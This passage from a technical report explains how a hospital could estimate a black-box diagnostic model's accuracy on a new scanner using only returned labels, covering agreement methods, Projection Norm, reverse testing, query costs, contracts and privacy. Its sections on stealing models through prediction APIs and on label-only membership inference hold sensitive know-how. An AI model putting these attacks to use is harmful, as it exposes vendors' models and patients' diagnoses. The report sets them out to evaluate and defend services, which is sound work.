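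When they replaced the follow-up questions with unrelated pieces of text, the model's replies still helped to predict correctness, though generally less well. This casts doubt on the idea that the replies are self-assessments. The predictor seems to pick up side effects of the model's internal state, which may not relate to correctness in the same way after a distribution shift.

### Calibrating against agreement

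Since labels are scarce, some researchers calibrate a model's confidence against the agreement among its repeated answers. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) does this and tests the result on new languages and subjects. It reports the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

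This number limits the error of an accuracy estimate. The difference between average confidence and overall accuracy is the sum of the groups' gaps, each weighted by its size. Gaps in opposite directions cancel in that sum but not in the calibration error, so

|average confidence − accuracy| ≤ expected calibration error.

When the mathematics questions changed language, the calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the model's own word probabilities. Average confidence would therefore have differed from accuracy by at most 8 percentage points, averaged over the models and languages tested. This is one of the few results here that bear directly on accuracy over a shifted dataset, and the error is small enough for a rough warning, but the shift removes the method's formal guarantee. When the type of mathematics changed, a variant that relied on word probabilities did worse than the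 uncalibrated probabilities, apparently because the relation between word probabilities and agreement differed between datasets. A model that repeats the same mistake would also distort the calibration, as it distorts self-consistency.

### Cost and identical answers

Language model providers charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. If each letter takes 500 tokens and the model's reasoning and answer take another 300, answering once for each of the 5,000 new letters costs $100, and answering ten times costs $1,000. Asking fifty follow-up questions per letter, each with 600 input tokens and 50 output tokens, would cost $2,125. Because GPT-6 Astra returns no probabilities, the hospital would have to repeat each question to estimate them, and ten repetitions would cost more than $21,000.

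Far fewer queries can be enough. Sam and colleagues found that five to ten follow-up questions gave an area of about 0.90 for one small Llama model on SQuAD, compared with 0.95 for all fifty. If the hospital needs only average agreement, getting two answers for each of 1,000 randomly chosen letters would cost $40 and give a standard error of at most 1.6 points. Each additional query may also reveal more of the patients' data or the vendor's model, which matters where privacy rules limit access.

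Repeating a query is pointless if the service always returns the same answer. Most image classifiers do, so the hospital must alter the scan before querying its detector again. A language model may also return the same answer each time if its temperature is zero or the service stores and reuses its replies. Every vote share is then 100% on both source and target data, and the threshold rule returns the source accuracy. With a language model, the hospital can introduce variation by rewording its instructions or reordering the options, provided the meaning stays the same.

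The user may be unable to control how random the answers are. When a GPT-6 model is reasoning, OpenAI's rule against log-probabilities also prevents developers from setting the temperature. Anthropic tells developers to omit temperature for Claude Fable 5.1 and its successor, and the earlier Claude Fable 5 accepts only a temperature of 1.0, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*. Repeated answers from these models can still differ, but the hospital can't reproduce the 0.7 that Bottman and colleagues used, or raise the temperature when nearly every letter gets ten identical answers. The hospital should collect answers for the checked letters and the new ones at about the same time, from the same model version. Otherwise, a change to the model could shift the vote shares even if the letters had not changed.

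## Training a local model on the labels the black box returns

The hospital can also train its own neural network on the detector's labels for the 5,000 new scans. The detector's weights and confidences stay hidden, but the hospital can read those of its own network and use them to judge how accurate the detector is on scans from the new scanner.

### Projection Norm

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with the Projection Norm*, compare the weights of two networks:

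1. Take a network that someone has already trained on other data, such as everyday photographs.
2. Train one copy of it further on the target inputs, treating the tested model's labels as correct.
3. Train another copy in the same way on equally many source inputs with their true labels.
4. Calculate the Euclidean distance between the two sets of weights (the square root of the sum of their squared differences).

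A larger distance predicts a higher error rate on the target data.

A linear model, which multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and adds the results, shows why. Suppose the correct weights for three features are (1, 1, 1). In the source inputs the third feature is always zero, so a model that starts with zero weights and trains on them ends up with (1, 1, 0). In the target inputs the second feature is always zero. The original model gives the third feature no weight, so its labels for the target inputs depend only on the first. A new model trained in the same way on those labels ends up with (1, 0, 0), a distance of 1 from the original weights. If the target inputs had varied in the same features as the source inputs, the distance would have been 0.

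The errors on the target data come from the third feature, whose weight should be 1 but is 0, while the distance comes from the second feature. Projection Norm measures how much of what the model learned from the source goes unused on the target, and treats this as a sign of how much the model failed to learn. Yu, Yang and colleagues prove that, for linear models, the average squared error is at most a constant times the squared distance. They assume that the same weights are correct for both datasets, which rules out World B, where the new scanner's specks look like lesions. They also assume that the parts of the correct weights that matter for the two datasets have equal length, as (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) do here, and that the datasets share only their main directions of variation.

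The table shows each score's average R² with the true error rate on artificially corrupted photographs and on sentence pairs from other collections. ATC uses the model's probabilities, while the other two scores need only the labels it returns.

| Task | Projection Norm | ATC | Plain agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.935 | 0.913 | 0.734 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.972 | 0.939 | 0.928 |
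| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 0.603 | 0.522 | 0.409 |

Most of Projection Norm's advantage came from severe shifts, where the confidence-based scores often predicted too few errors. On CIFAR-100, its mistakes were almost uncorrelated with those of plain agreement (0.05), so a user with only labels might get better estimates by combining the two. Yu, Yang and colleagues combined Projection Norm only with ATC, and this raised R² from 0.978 to 0.982.

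The method needs a fairly large number of inputs. On CIFAR-100, R² was 0.972 with 5,000 target images, 0.942 with 1,000 and 0.466 with 100. The hospital has only 1,000 source scans, so it would train each copy on 1,000 scans. The returned labels can work better than true labels. Training on the true target labels instead lowered R² for one network on CIFAR-10 from 0.980 to 0.833.

Projection Norm also increases with differences that don't cause errors. In the linear example, if the target inputs varied only in the first feature, the distance would still be 1, but the model would make no errors. Yu, Yang and colleagues found the same weakness under label shift, when they split the CIFAR-100 test images into groups of easier and harder classes. Projection Norm typically predicted too many errors and did worse than the older methods. A hospital that now sees a different share of diseased patients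 could therefore get a score that overstates the model's errors.

In these experiments, the tested model started from the same pre-trained network as the two copies and learned from the same source data. A vendor's detector probably differs in both respects. The hospital could train the source copy on the detector's labels instead of the diagnoses, so that both copies imitate the detector. There seems to be no published test of this, nor any test from 2025 or 2026 of Projection Norm on a commercial black box.

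The result is a distance, such as 1.8, whose size depends on the network and how long it trains. ALine also needs only labels from the tested model, but it returns an accuracy estimate directly.

### The reverse test

The reverse test trains a network on the target inputs with the returned labels, then measures its accuracy on the labelled source data. If the black box labelled the target data badly, the network should learn bad rules and do poorly on the source.

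Researchers first used this test to choose between models adapted to new data. *Gotta Adapt 'Em All* (2018) describes a version with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each source image according to the most similar target images. It uses the tested model's internal features to measure similarity, so the hospital would have to use another network's features.

The score has an awkward property. If the new network learned to copy the hospital's detector perfectly, it would be right on exactly 90% of the source scans, because that is the detector's own accuracy there. The hospital already knows this number, and it says nothing about the new scanner. A different score only shows that the labels on the new scans taught the network something other than the detector's behaviour on the old ones. This can happen when the detector is working well, and may not happen when it is failing:

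| Detector on the new scans | What the new network learns | Its accuracy on the source scans |
|---|---|---|
| Works well, and the scans resemble the old ones | The detector's usual rule | About 90% |
| Works well, but the scans look very different | Signs of disease as they appear only on the new scanner | Low |
| Flags scans because they are darker | That darkness means disease | Low |
| Makes scattered, random mistakes | The usual rule, because the mistakes partly cancel out | Up to about 90% |
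| Mistakes specks for lesions (World B) | That lesion-like marks mean disease | About 90% |

In World B, the network learns a rule that is wrong for the new scans but right for the old ones, where such marks are lesions. *Domain Adaptation Principal Component Analysis* (2022) notes that the score can also be called "self-consistency", which describes it better than "accuracy" does. Consistent mistakes get a high score if the rule behind them works on the source data.

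### Reverse classification accuracy for medical images

The reverse test has been tried most thoroughly in segmentation, the task of marking which points of an image belong to an organ. In *Reverse Classification Accuracy*, Valindria, Lavdas and colleagues (2017) train a reverse model on a single new image and its predicted outline, then use it to outline the same organ in reference images that experts have already marked. They score each result with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area two outlines share divided by the sum of their areas, and runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. They use the best score, rather than the average, as the estimate for the new image, because a model trained on one image can only be expected to work on similar images.

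One image is enough to train a local model because it contains thousands of labelled points. The hospital's detector returns one label per scan, so the hospital would have to train on many scans together and would get one score for the whole set rather than a score for each patient.

Valindria and colleagues tested the method on whole-body scans of 35 volunteers, with 15 organs and bones in each. The best reverse model aligned the new image with each reference image and carried the outline across. Its estimates correlated with the true Dice scores at 0.955 or more, with average errors of 0.05 to 0.07. Small neural networks had average errors above 0.2 and often gave scores of zero to good outlines of small structures, probably because one image contained too few examples to learn from. A good black box can therefore fail the test when the reverse model is too weak to learn from correct labels.

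The bladder showed the opposite problem, in that a poor predicted outline could receive a good score. The reverse model could still learn from it what a bladder looks like and outline the bladder well in at least one reference image. A rough outline was apparently enough because the bladder is unusually bright in one type of scan.

*Automated Quality Control in Image Segmentation* (2019) tested the method on 4,800 heart scans from the UK Biobank, a large health study. On 7,250 scans, the method's results were comparable to those of manual quality control.

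*ConfIC-RCA* (Cosarinsky, Billot and colleagues, 2025) is a newer version that adds a range to each estimate. It replaces the trained reverse model with a general segmentation model that can work from an example without further training, which cuts the time per image from about a minute to less than a second. On one set of microscope images of cell nuclei, the estimates from one such model had a correlation of about 0.76 with the true scores, while the alignment method failed completely.

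Cosarinsky and colleagues first set the range from the 30th to the 90th percentile of the scores on the reference images. They then widen it by a margin chosen on other images with known outlines, so that it includes the true score for 90% of them. If the new images come from the same distribution as these, the range should include the true score at least 90% of the time. Across ten datasets and three kinds of reverse model, the ranges included the true score between 82% and 96% of the time. Cosarinsky and colleagues attribute the shortfalls to differences between the images used to set the margin and those used for testing, since the ranges reached 90% in controlled tests where both came from the same distribution. They warn that a change of scanner could make the ranges include the true score less often.

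Cosarinsky and colleagues recently tested the reverse idea without scores, using a method that needs only the returned outlines. Most of the poor outlines in their tests came from networks saved partway through training, so the results may not hold for a finished product's errors. There seems to be no comparable test from 2025 or 2026 for classifiers that return a single label per image.

### A copy that has confidences

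Another possibility is to train a network to imitate the detector as closely as possible, then use the copy's confidences in place of the missing ones:

1. Collect the detector's labels for the source and target scans.
2. Train a network to predict these labels from half of the scans, and record its confidence in the detector's label for each scan in the other half. Then swap the halves, so that the network never rates a scan it has trained on.
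3. Apply ATC to these borrowed confidences, setting its threshold on the source scans.

The copy learns to predict which label the detector will return, not whether that label is right, so imitating the detector better can make the estimate worse. Suppose the detector labels every scan of a certain kind "positive" and is right for 60% of them. A good copy will still be nearly 100% confident in "positive" for these scans. A perfect copy would be 100% confident for every scan, so no threshold would work, just as with bare labels.

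An imperfect copy is less confident on scans where the detector's labels are hard to predict. On some of these scans, the detector's decision will be close, so it is more likely to be wrong. Others may be unusual, and the detector may still label them well because its vendor trained it on far more data.

Research on distillation, in which a small student model learns from a larger teacher, gives more reasons for caution. The student usually learns from all the teacher's probabilities, but *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) points out that even this transfers accuracy without necessarily transferring calibration. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026), the teacher had an average confidence of 74.5% but an accuracy of 44.7%, and its student was also overconfident, at 48% and 26.6%.

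The hospital's copy would have even less to learn from. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) includes students trained only on the teacher's top-1 outputs. Where confidence was low, students of smaller teachers tended to be overconfident and students of larger teachers underconfident. The hospital doesn't know how large its detector is, so it couldn't even predict which of these errors its copy would make.

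Another model's confidence scores can still help to rank the black box's answers by how likely they are to be right. *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (2023) used probabilities from a separate language model that had not been trained to imitate the black box. These probabilities distinguished the black box's right answers from its wrong ones better than the confidence the black box stated when prompted. But ranking answers well doesn't guarantee a good estimate of overall accuracy on new data.

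*Prototypical Distillation and Debiased Tuning for Black-box Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2024) trains a copy on hard labels to get a local model that works better on the target data than the original. It measures the local model's accuracy but does not use that model to estimate the original's accuracy. There seems to be no published test, in 2025–2026 or earlier, of how accurately a copy trained on hard labels estimates the original's accuracy after a shift.

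### What contracts say about imitation

A customer may also need permission to train on the returned labels. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement prohibits reverse engineering. It also prohibits using output to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products, "except for a Permitted Exception", so a customer should check what that exception covers. OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) prohibited "model extraction or stealing attacks" but allowed customers to train classifiers on the output, provided they did not distribute or sell the classifiers. A network used only within the hospital to evaluate a service would seem to qualify.

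Anthropic's terms in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* prohibit customers from reverse engineering or duplicating the service, or using it to train competing models without Anthropic's approval. A local copy used for evaluation wouldn't compete with the original, but a vendor could argue that it is a duplicate.

The detector's vendor will have its own contract. Projection Norm and the reverse test also involve training on the detector's output, so the hospital should ask for written permission to use all three methods for internal evaluation only.

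### Turning a score into an accuracy

Projection Norm and the reverse test each produce a score that the hospital must convert into an accuracy. It can do this as it would with vote shares, by running the detector on many altered versions of its source scans and fitting a line from score to true accuracy. For the reverse test, the hospital would have to split its source scans, training the network on altered scans from one half and testing it on unaltered scans from the other.

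Deng and Zheng introduced this approach as AutoEval in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?* (2020). They made 3,000 versions of a set of handwritten digits and 1,600 versions of a set of photographs in 12 classes. For each version, they cut out the digits or objects, placed them on random backgrounds and applied three of six alterations, such as rotation or a change of brightness. They fitted their models on some of the versions and checked them on the rest.

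Their score was the Fréchet distance between the source data and each version, which compares the averages and covariances of the classifier's internal features. Its rank correlation with accuracy was about −0.91 for both digits and photographs. They fitted a straight line to this score, and also trained a small neural network that used the averages and covariances directly. They then tested both on real datasets:

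| Real dataset | True accuracy | Straight line | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 25.5% | 26.3% | 27.5% |
| Handwritten digits from another source (USPS) | 64.1% | 50.1% | 64.1% |
| Photographs (Pascal) | 86.1% | 83.9% | 87.8% |
| Photographs (Caltech) | 93.4% | 79.8% | 89.4% |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 88.8% | 83.2% | 91.8% |

The line's estimate for Caltech was almost 14 points too low. Caltech's photographs have plain backgrounds and prominent objects, which makes them very different from the source photographs but easy to classify. The line can't account for this because its estimate always falls as the difference grows. The neural network did better because it used more information about the images, but it needed many more altered versions than the line, which was reasonably stable with as few as 50.

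Deng and Zheng's score uses the classifier's features, so their results don't show how well the procedure works with labels alone. Later work has the same limitation. *Scoring Your Prediction on Unseen Data*, by Chen, Zhang and Song, combines the model's outputs and features with measures of the image itself, such as blurriness. The method won a 2023 competition. Its root mean squared error was between 3 and 4 points on 40 validation datasets, most of them made up of altered images, but 6.37 points on the competition's 100 unknown datasets. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) trains an evaluator that can adapt quickly to a new model but also relies on internal features.

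The 2025 benchmark by Deng, Tu and colleagues comes closest to a recent label-only test. On its mostly artificial shifts, Class Transport Distance tracked accuracy closely using only the counts of predicted classes. But no test from 2025 or 2026 seems to fit a line to a label-only score on artificial shifts and then report the error of the resulting accuracy estimates on real shifts.

Fitting the line can also take a lot of work. Fifty versions of 1,000 scans require 50,000 queries, ten times as many as the new scans need. With Projection Norm, the hospital would also have to train a network for every version. *Shapley-Guided Utility Learning for Effective Graph Inference Data Valuation* (2025) rejects the method for this reason in a setting with many datasets to evaluate.

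### When the real shift is unlike the artificial ones

Suppose the hospital uses Projection Norm and gets these results from its source scans:

| Source scans | Distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1.0 | 90% |
| With added noise | 1.5 | 80% |
| Blurred | 2.0 | 70% |

Each 0.1 increase in distance corresponds to a two-point drop in accuracy. If the distance for the new scanner is 1.8, the estimated accuracy is 74%. But if the new scanner mainly changes the contrast, the distance could be the same while the detector's accuracy stays at 88%, which would make the estimate 14 points too low.

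The accuracy estimate can also be much too high. Yu, Yang and colleagues fitted a line on ordinary corruptions of CIFAR-10 and applied it to adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes designed to fool the model. The line predicted an error rate of 28.1% when the model was wrong on every image. The confidence-based methods predicted error rates below zero.

The hospital can partly gauge this risk by leaving out one kind of alteration at a time when fitting the line. If a line fitted to noisy and blurred scans gives poor estimates for scans with altered contrast, it may do just as badly on the new scanner. The hospital should also combine alterations with changes in the share of diseased patients. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* points out that most methods make strong assumptions about where a change comes from, even though population changes and data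 faults can occur together.

Adding more kinds of alteration won't always help. The hospital could imitate World B by erasing the lesions from its diseased source scans and adding lesion-like specks to scans chosen without regard to disease. The detector's accuracy would fall to about 50%. But the altered scans and their returned labels would look just like ordinary ones, so Projection Norm and the reverse test would give about the same scores as before. The same score would correspond to accuracies of both 90% and 50%, so no line relating score to accuracy could fit both.

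## Estimating when the data or the model may not be shared

The methods so far require someone to gather the scans, the detector's labels and any reference models in one place. Privacy law may forbid the hospital to send scans to an outside evaluator, and the vendor may refuse to hand over the detector. The people whose scans the vendor used for training may also not want anyone to learn that they were patients.

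A measure that protects one of these parties may do nothing for the others. Returning only labels makes a vendor's model harder to copy and reveals less about its training data, but it doesn't protect the hospital's own patients, because the detector has to read their scans either way. If the detector runs on the hospital's computers, the scans stay at the hospital. If it is an online service, the vendor already receives every scan, and the hospital's remaining concern is what it sends to anyone else.

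### Why vendors return only labels

Confidences make a model much easier to copy. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, demonstrated this most simply on logistic regression, a classifier that multiplies each of d measurements by a weight, adds a constant β and converts the total into a confidence p. For an input x and weights w,

log(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β.

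The customer knows x and p, so each query gives one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns. If the model uses 20 measurements, 21 queries are generally enough to find every weight. On Amazon's service, 650 queries over 70 seconds were enough to copy a logistic regression for handwritten digits exactly.

A label shows only which side of the decision boundary an input falls on, so someone copying the model has to search for the boundary. Tramèr and colleagues' label-only attacks still matched several types of model on more than 99% of possible inputs, but needed up to 100 times as many queries as attacks that use confidence scores. Tramèr and colleagues list several motives for copying a model, including avoiding the vendor's fees, learning about the training data and finding inputs that get past a spam or fraud filter.

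Later work supports the same conclusion for neural networks. According to *ADS-C* (2026), when a service returns probabilities, training on them is the strongest and most common way to copy its model. But *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025) used only predicted classes and a limited number of queries to copy networks that classify the members of a graph, such as the users of a social network. Withholding probabilities therefore makes copying harder but does not prevent it.

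Vendors also worry about membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. If a vendor trained a model only on scans from patients with one disease, learning that someone's scan was in the training data would reveal their diagnosis. *Enhanced Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks with Fewer Queries* (Li, Li et al., 2025) studies attackers who see only the predicted labels.

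Hiding the scores gives limited protection here too. The survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (2021) reports that returning only the label makes some attacks less accurate, but that attacks designed for labels still work well. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) found that defences which disguise the scores hardly affect these attacks, because the defences leave the labels almost unchanged. One such attack submits altered copies of a record and checks how many keep their label, since a model's predictions are often more stable on inputs it was trained on. The hospital would do the same to measure vote shares, so a vendor could mistake the hospital's evaluation for an attack.

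### When the vendor changes the answers

Some defences alter the labels themselves. *Guarding the Privacy of Label-Only Access to Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) presents LUCID, which sets a formal limit on what the labels reveal about any one training record. LUCID randomises the label only for inputs whose label might depend on a single record. This lowered accuracy by 1.1% to 1.4%, depending on the strength of the guarantee, whereas randomising every label lowered it by 28.7% to 38.1%.

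A cruder defence flips some labels at random, and *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* tests a version that flips 10%. If the hospital's vendor did this to a detector with 90% accuracy, 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the answers would be correct. The hospital could still get a good estimate if the vendor flipped labels in the same way on the source scans and the new scans, because 82% would then be the accuracy of the service it uses.

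The estimate goes wrong if the flipping starts after the detector labels the source scans but before it labels the new ones. Suppose the detector and a reference model agreed on 85% of the source scans, and the new scanner makes no difference to either. With 10% of the detector's labels flipped, they would agree on only 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 15% = 78% of the new scans. Someone using agreement-on-the-line would attribute the drop to the scanner.

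A vendor might well treat customers differently in this way. In *Caliber*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose adding random noise to the logits for accounts that appear to be copying the model, while other customers receive unaltered answers. They mention a report by Anthropic of more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 accounts that were trying to reproduce its models' abilities. Detectors can't reliably distinguish such campaigns from heavy legitimate use. They argue that providers could flag accounts more readily under their scheme, because a mistaken flag degrades an account's answers instead of blocking it.

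*Caliber* is for services that return scores, but enough noise also changes the top label. If two classes have logits that differ by d, and each logit gets independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the top label stays the same with probability Φ(d/(√2σ)). For σ = 1, that probability is 92% when the gap is 2 and 64% when it is 0.5.

A hospital that submits 50,000 altered scans in a week could easily look like it is trying to copy the model. *Caliber* includes a version in which the input determines the noise, so the hospital may not be able to detect the noise by sending the same scan twice. Each altered copy would still get its own noise, which would lower the vote shares for reasons unrelated to the hospital's scanner. To guard against this, the hospital can tell the vendor about the evaluation in advance and rerun some of its source scans afterwards to see whether their labels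 have changed.

### Testing on public images that resemble the private ones

Now suppose the hospital hasn't bought the detector yet. It wants to know how the detector would perform on its new scanner, but it may not send patients' scans to the vendor, and the vendor won't install the product for a trial. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DAAP*, address this situation by using a public dataset as a go-between:

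1. Take a public dataset for the same task.
2. Alter its inputs with adversarial perturbations, which are small changes computed to push some measurement in a chosen direction, until they resemble the private target data.
3. Run the model on the altered public inputs, and use its performance there to estimate its accuracy on the private data.

Distribution-Aware Adversarial Perturbation (DAAP) has a white-box version, for models whose internals are visible, and a black-box version. The white-box version alters the public inputs to reduce differences in the entropy of the model's outputs. A customer with only labels can't use this version, because bare labels always have zero entropy.

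The black-box version uses distribution discriminators, which are models trained to tell which of two datasets an input came from. When a good discriminator can no longer tell the altered public scans from the hospital's, the two sets are alike in every feature it has learned to detect.

Top-1 predictions would be enough if the discriminator compared the images themselves. The hospital could train it without any output from the detector. If the public scans came with diagnoses, the vendor would only have to return a label for each altered scan, and the hospital could count how many were right. A discriminator that compared the detector's outputs would be much less useful with only top-1 labels. It could compare only how often each class occurred, so the alterations might match the class counts without making the public scans look like the hospital's.

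The public data may also contain a different share of diseased patients than the hospital's own data. Suppose the hospital alters 2,000 public scans, 400 of them from people with the disease, and the detector is right on 300 of the diseased scans (75%) and 1,360 of the healthy ones (85%). Its accuracy on all these scans is 83%. But if half of the hospital's own patients have the disease, the figure to use is the average of 75% and 85%, which is 80%.

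Cao and colleagues report that DAAP gave accurate estimates on the corrupted CIFAR photographs (CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C) and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The results on corrupted photographs are fairly weak evidence that DAAP would work for the hospital, since many older estimators also do well on them but fail on medical images from other sites.

DAAP makes two assumptions that would worry a hospital. The first is that the alterations do not change the true class of a public scan, which they could do when a lesion can be only a few pixels. The second is that they affect the detector as the new scanner would, but adversarial changes can fool a classifier in ways that no scanner does. DAAP also cannot distinguish World A from World B, because the altered public scans would be the same in both.

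The altered scans also depend on the private ones and may contain some information about them. Keeping the originals in the building does not by itself limit how much an outsider could infer from the altered scans, so the hospital would need a separate privacy analysis before sending those out.

*Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation of Deep Visual Models using Domain-Adaptive Adversarial Perturbation* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2023) also uses adversarial changes, but for users who lack the labelled source data, for instance because those are confidential. The method computes the changes through the tested model, so the model's predicted labels are not enough. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (2025) presents PAPE, a method for two-class models on tabular data that needs the model's predictions and probabilities but not the model itself. It did better than its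 competitors on over 900 combinations of census dataset and model. A vendor could allow the use of PAPE without revealing any weights, but would have to share the model's probabilities.

### What has to leave the hospital

Once the hospital uses the detector, it has a label for every new scan. If it asks an outside evaluator to estimate accuracy, the label-only methods differ greatly in what it has to send:

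| What the hospital sends out | What the evaluator can use it for |
|---|---|
| The number of scans with each label | Confusion-matrix correction, distance from a reference mix |
| One label per scan | Agreement methods, when somebody else holds the reference models' labels |
| Altered copies of each scan, or repeated questions | Vote shares and self-consistency |
| The scans and their labels, for training | Projection Norm, the reverse test, self-training ensembles, a critic |

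The hospital can often move a method up the table by doing more of the work itself. If it runs the reference models on its own computers, an agreement method needs only counts. Three models and two classes give eight possible combinations of labels, and Dawid and Skene's method uses only the number of scans with each combination. Agreement-on-the-line needs even less from the new scans, only the number on which each pair of models agrees.

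If the detector runs inside the hospital, repeated queries don't leave it. With an online service, the vendor receives ten versions of a scan instead of one. This probably reveals little more about the patient, since the vendor already has the original scan, but it makes the hospital's traffic look more suspicious. With a language model, rewording a referral letter doesn't remove the patient's details.

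A hospital that can train its own networks could compute Projection Norm on site and release only the resulting distance. It should keep the trained networks private, however. They were trained on the new patients' scans, so an outsider with access to the networks could use membership inference to find out who those patients were.

### Releasing counts with differential privacy

Even counts can reveal something about an individual. An outsider who knows the labels of 4,999 out of 5,000 patients can work out the last label from the totals. Differential privacy limits this risk. *Dissecting Distribution Inference* (2022) describes it as a guarantee that limits how well anyone can use a calculation's output to tell apart two neighbouring datasets, here meaning datasets that differ in one record. Changing one record can multiply the probability of any published result by at most exp(ε), so a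 smaller ε gives stronger protection.

The usual way to protect a count is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, whose density at x is exp(−|x|/s)/(2s) for a scale s. The hospital's true counts are 2,750 "positive" and 2,250 "negative". If one patient's label had been different, they might have been 2,749 and 2,251. Changing a count by one changes the probability of a given published number by a factor of at most exp(1/s), so changing both counts changes the probability of a given published pair by at most exp(2/s). For ε = 1, the hospital therefore needs s = 2.

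The standard deviation of this noise is √2 × 2, or about 2.8 scans, which is 0.06% of the 5,000. The confusion-matrix correction divides an error in the flagged share by 0.80, so the noise shifts the estimated share of diseased patients by about 0.07 percentage points. The estimated accuracy shifts by less than 0.01 points, because the detector's sensitivity and specificity are only ten points apart. Sampling error in the same estimate was about one point, so the privacy noise adds almost nothing to the total error.

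If the total of 5,000 is already public, the hospital can publish only the "positive" count. Changing one record then changes only one number by one, so noise of scale 1 is enough.

The noise matters more for small groups. In a clinic with 50 scans, a standard deviation of 2.8 scans is almost six percentage points, which the correction increases to seven points on the share of diseased patients. Protecting patients with several scans also requires more noise. If one patient might have three scans, changing that patient's data could alter each of the two counts by three, so the noise scale would have to be 6 to protect the patient rather than a single scan. The privacy loss from repeated releases about the same patients adds up. Ten releases at ε = 1 guarantee only ε = 10, which allows one patient's data to change the probability of a given set of results by a factor of up to about 22,000.

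Differential privacy does not hide the hospital's overall case mix. *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks* (2021) notes that, for trained models, the guarantee obscures each individual's contribution, while an adversary may want a statistic of the whole population. Anyone who reads the hospital's noisy counts will still learn that the detector flagged about 55% of its patients. If that is commercially sensitive, the hospital has to restrict who receives the counts.

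Agreement counts are as easy to protect as class counts. With three models and two labels, either all three pairs agree on a scan or exactly one pair does. Changing one scan's labels therefore alters at most two of the three agreement counts, each by one, so noise of scale 2 again gives ε = 1.

Releasing agreement scan by scan reveals far more. If a list showed where the detector and a reference model disagreed, anyone who could match a row to a patient would learn that the case was doubtful. Removing names may not prevent this if the list keeps the order or dates of the scans.

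The hospital could protect each row with randomised response, which reports the truth with a fixed probability and the opposite otherwise. For ε = 1, that probability is e/(1 + e), or 73%. An evaluator who knows this probability can still estimate the overall agreement rate, but the added noise has a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points. Adding Laplace noise to a single agreement count, also at ε = 1, gives a standard deviation of 0.03 points, almost 50 times smaller.

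The protected rows are also of little use for finding doubtful cases. If the models actually disagree on 21.5% of scans, only 43% of the reported disagreements are real. A hospital that wants to use model agreement to choose which scans a radiologist rechecks should keep the unaltered list on site and publish only the totals.

### Secure computation and proofs of evaluation

Differential privacy limits what a published result reveals, while secure computation protects the data during the calculation. Homomorphic encryption lets a server add and multiply encrypted numbers without being able to read them. In multi-party computation, several parties each hold a share of the data that looks meaningless on its own, and they compute the result together. Either technique could in principle let the detector process the hospital's scans without the vendor seeing the scans or the hospital seeing the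 weights.

The amount of computation depends on how much of the work has to be secret. In *Secure Shapley Value for Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, Zheng, Cao and Yoshikawa (2023) needed to test many hidden models on hidden data to measure how much each participant had contributed to a jointly trained model. Multiplying encrypted test data by encrypted models was extremely slow. Their protocol, SecSV, uses two servers and a mixture of techniques to avoid those multiplications, which made it 7.2 to 36.6 times as fast as a version that relied on homomorphic encryption alone. It also skips some test samples, with little effect on the measured accuracy.

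The hospital may need to secure only the last step, comparing the two models' labels. If it has the detector's labels and another company has the reference model's labels for the same scans, they can use a secure protocol to count the matches and reveal only the total, without exchanging labels. Comparing 5,000 pairs of labels takes far less computation than running a neural network on 5,000 encrypted scans. Anyone publishing the total should still add noise, because secure computation returns the exact count, which can reveal information about a patient.

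With a zero-knowledge proof, the hospital doesn't have to trust the vendor about which model produced the labels. The vendor first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. It can then prove to the hospital that a given set of labels came from those weights, without revealing anything else about the model. If correct labels are available for the test data, the vendor can also prove the model's accuracy on that data.

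Such a proof would stop the vendor from secretly using a better model for the evaluation than for daily work, replacing the model between the source scans and the new ones, or adding noise to the labels it returns to a suspicious-looking account. But a proof of 90% accuracy on the vendor's own test set would not show whether that set resembles the hospital's patients or whether its diagnoses are correct.

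Checking a proof is usually quick, but producing one takes far more computation than running the model, and the computation grows with the model's size. A hospital with one detector can rerun a sample of source scans to notice a changed model, which takes much less computation but gives weaker evidence.

Neither technique supplies the missing diagnoses. In World B, a vendor could prove that the detector flagged 2,750 of the 5,000 scans, and a secure protocol could compute the estimate from the counts without error, but the result would be the same mistaken 90%. If doctors later diagnosed some of the new scans, the same tools could compute the detector's accuracy on them without showing the vendor the diagnoses.

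## Checking the estimate and deciding how many labels to buy

The hospital's second detector was right on 90% of the source scans and flagged 3,500 of the 5,000 new ones. Suppose agreement-on-the-line estimates its accuracy on the new scanner at 83%. Before acting on that estimate, the hospital needs to know how far off it could be, and whether paying for a few diagnoses would give a better estimate for the money.

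### Sampling noise and false assumptions

A label-free estimate can be wrong because of sampling noise, since another 5,000 scans from the same machine would give slightly different counts. It can also be wrong because the method's assumption is false.

The hospital can measure sampling noise with a bootstrap. It draws 5,000 scans at random from the new scans and 1,000 from the source scans, allowing repeats, and recomputes the estimate. It does this a thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as a range, which covers only sampling noise.

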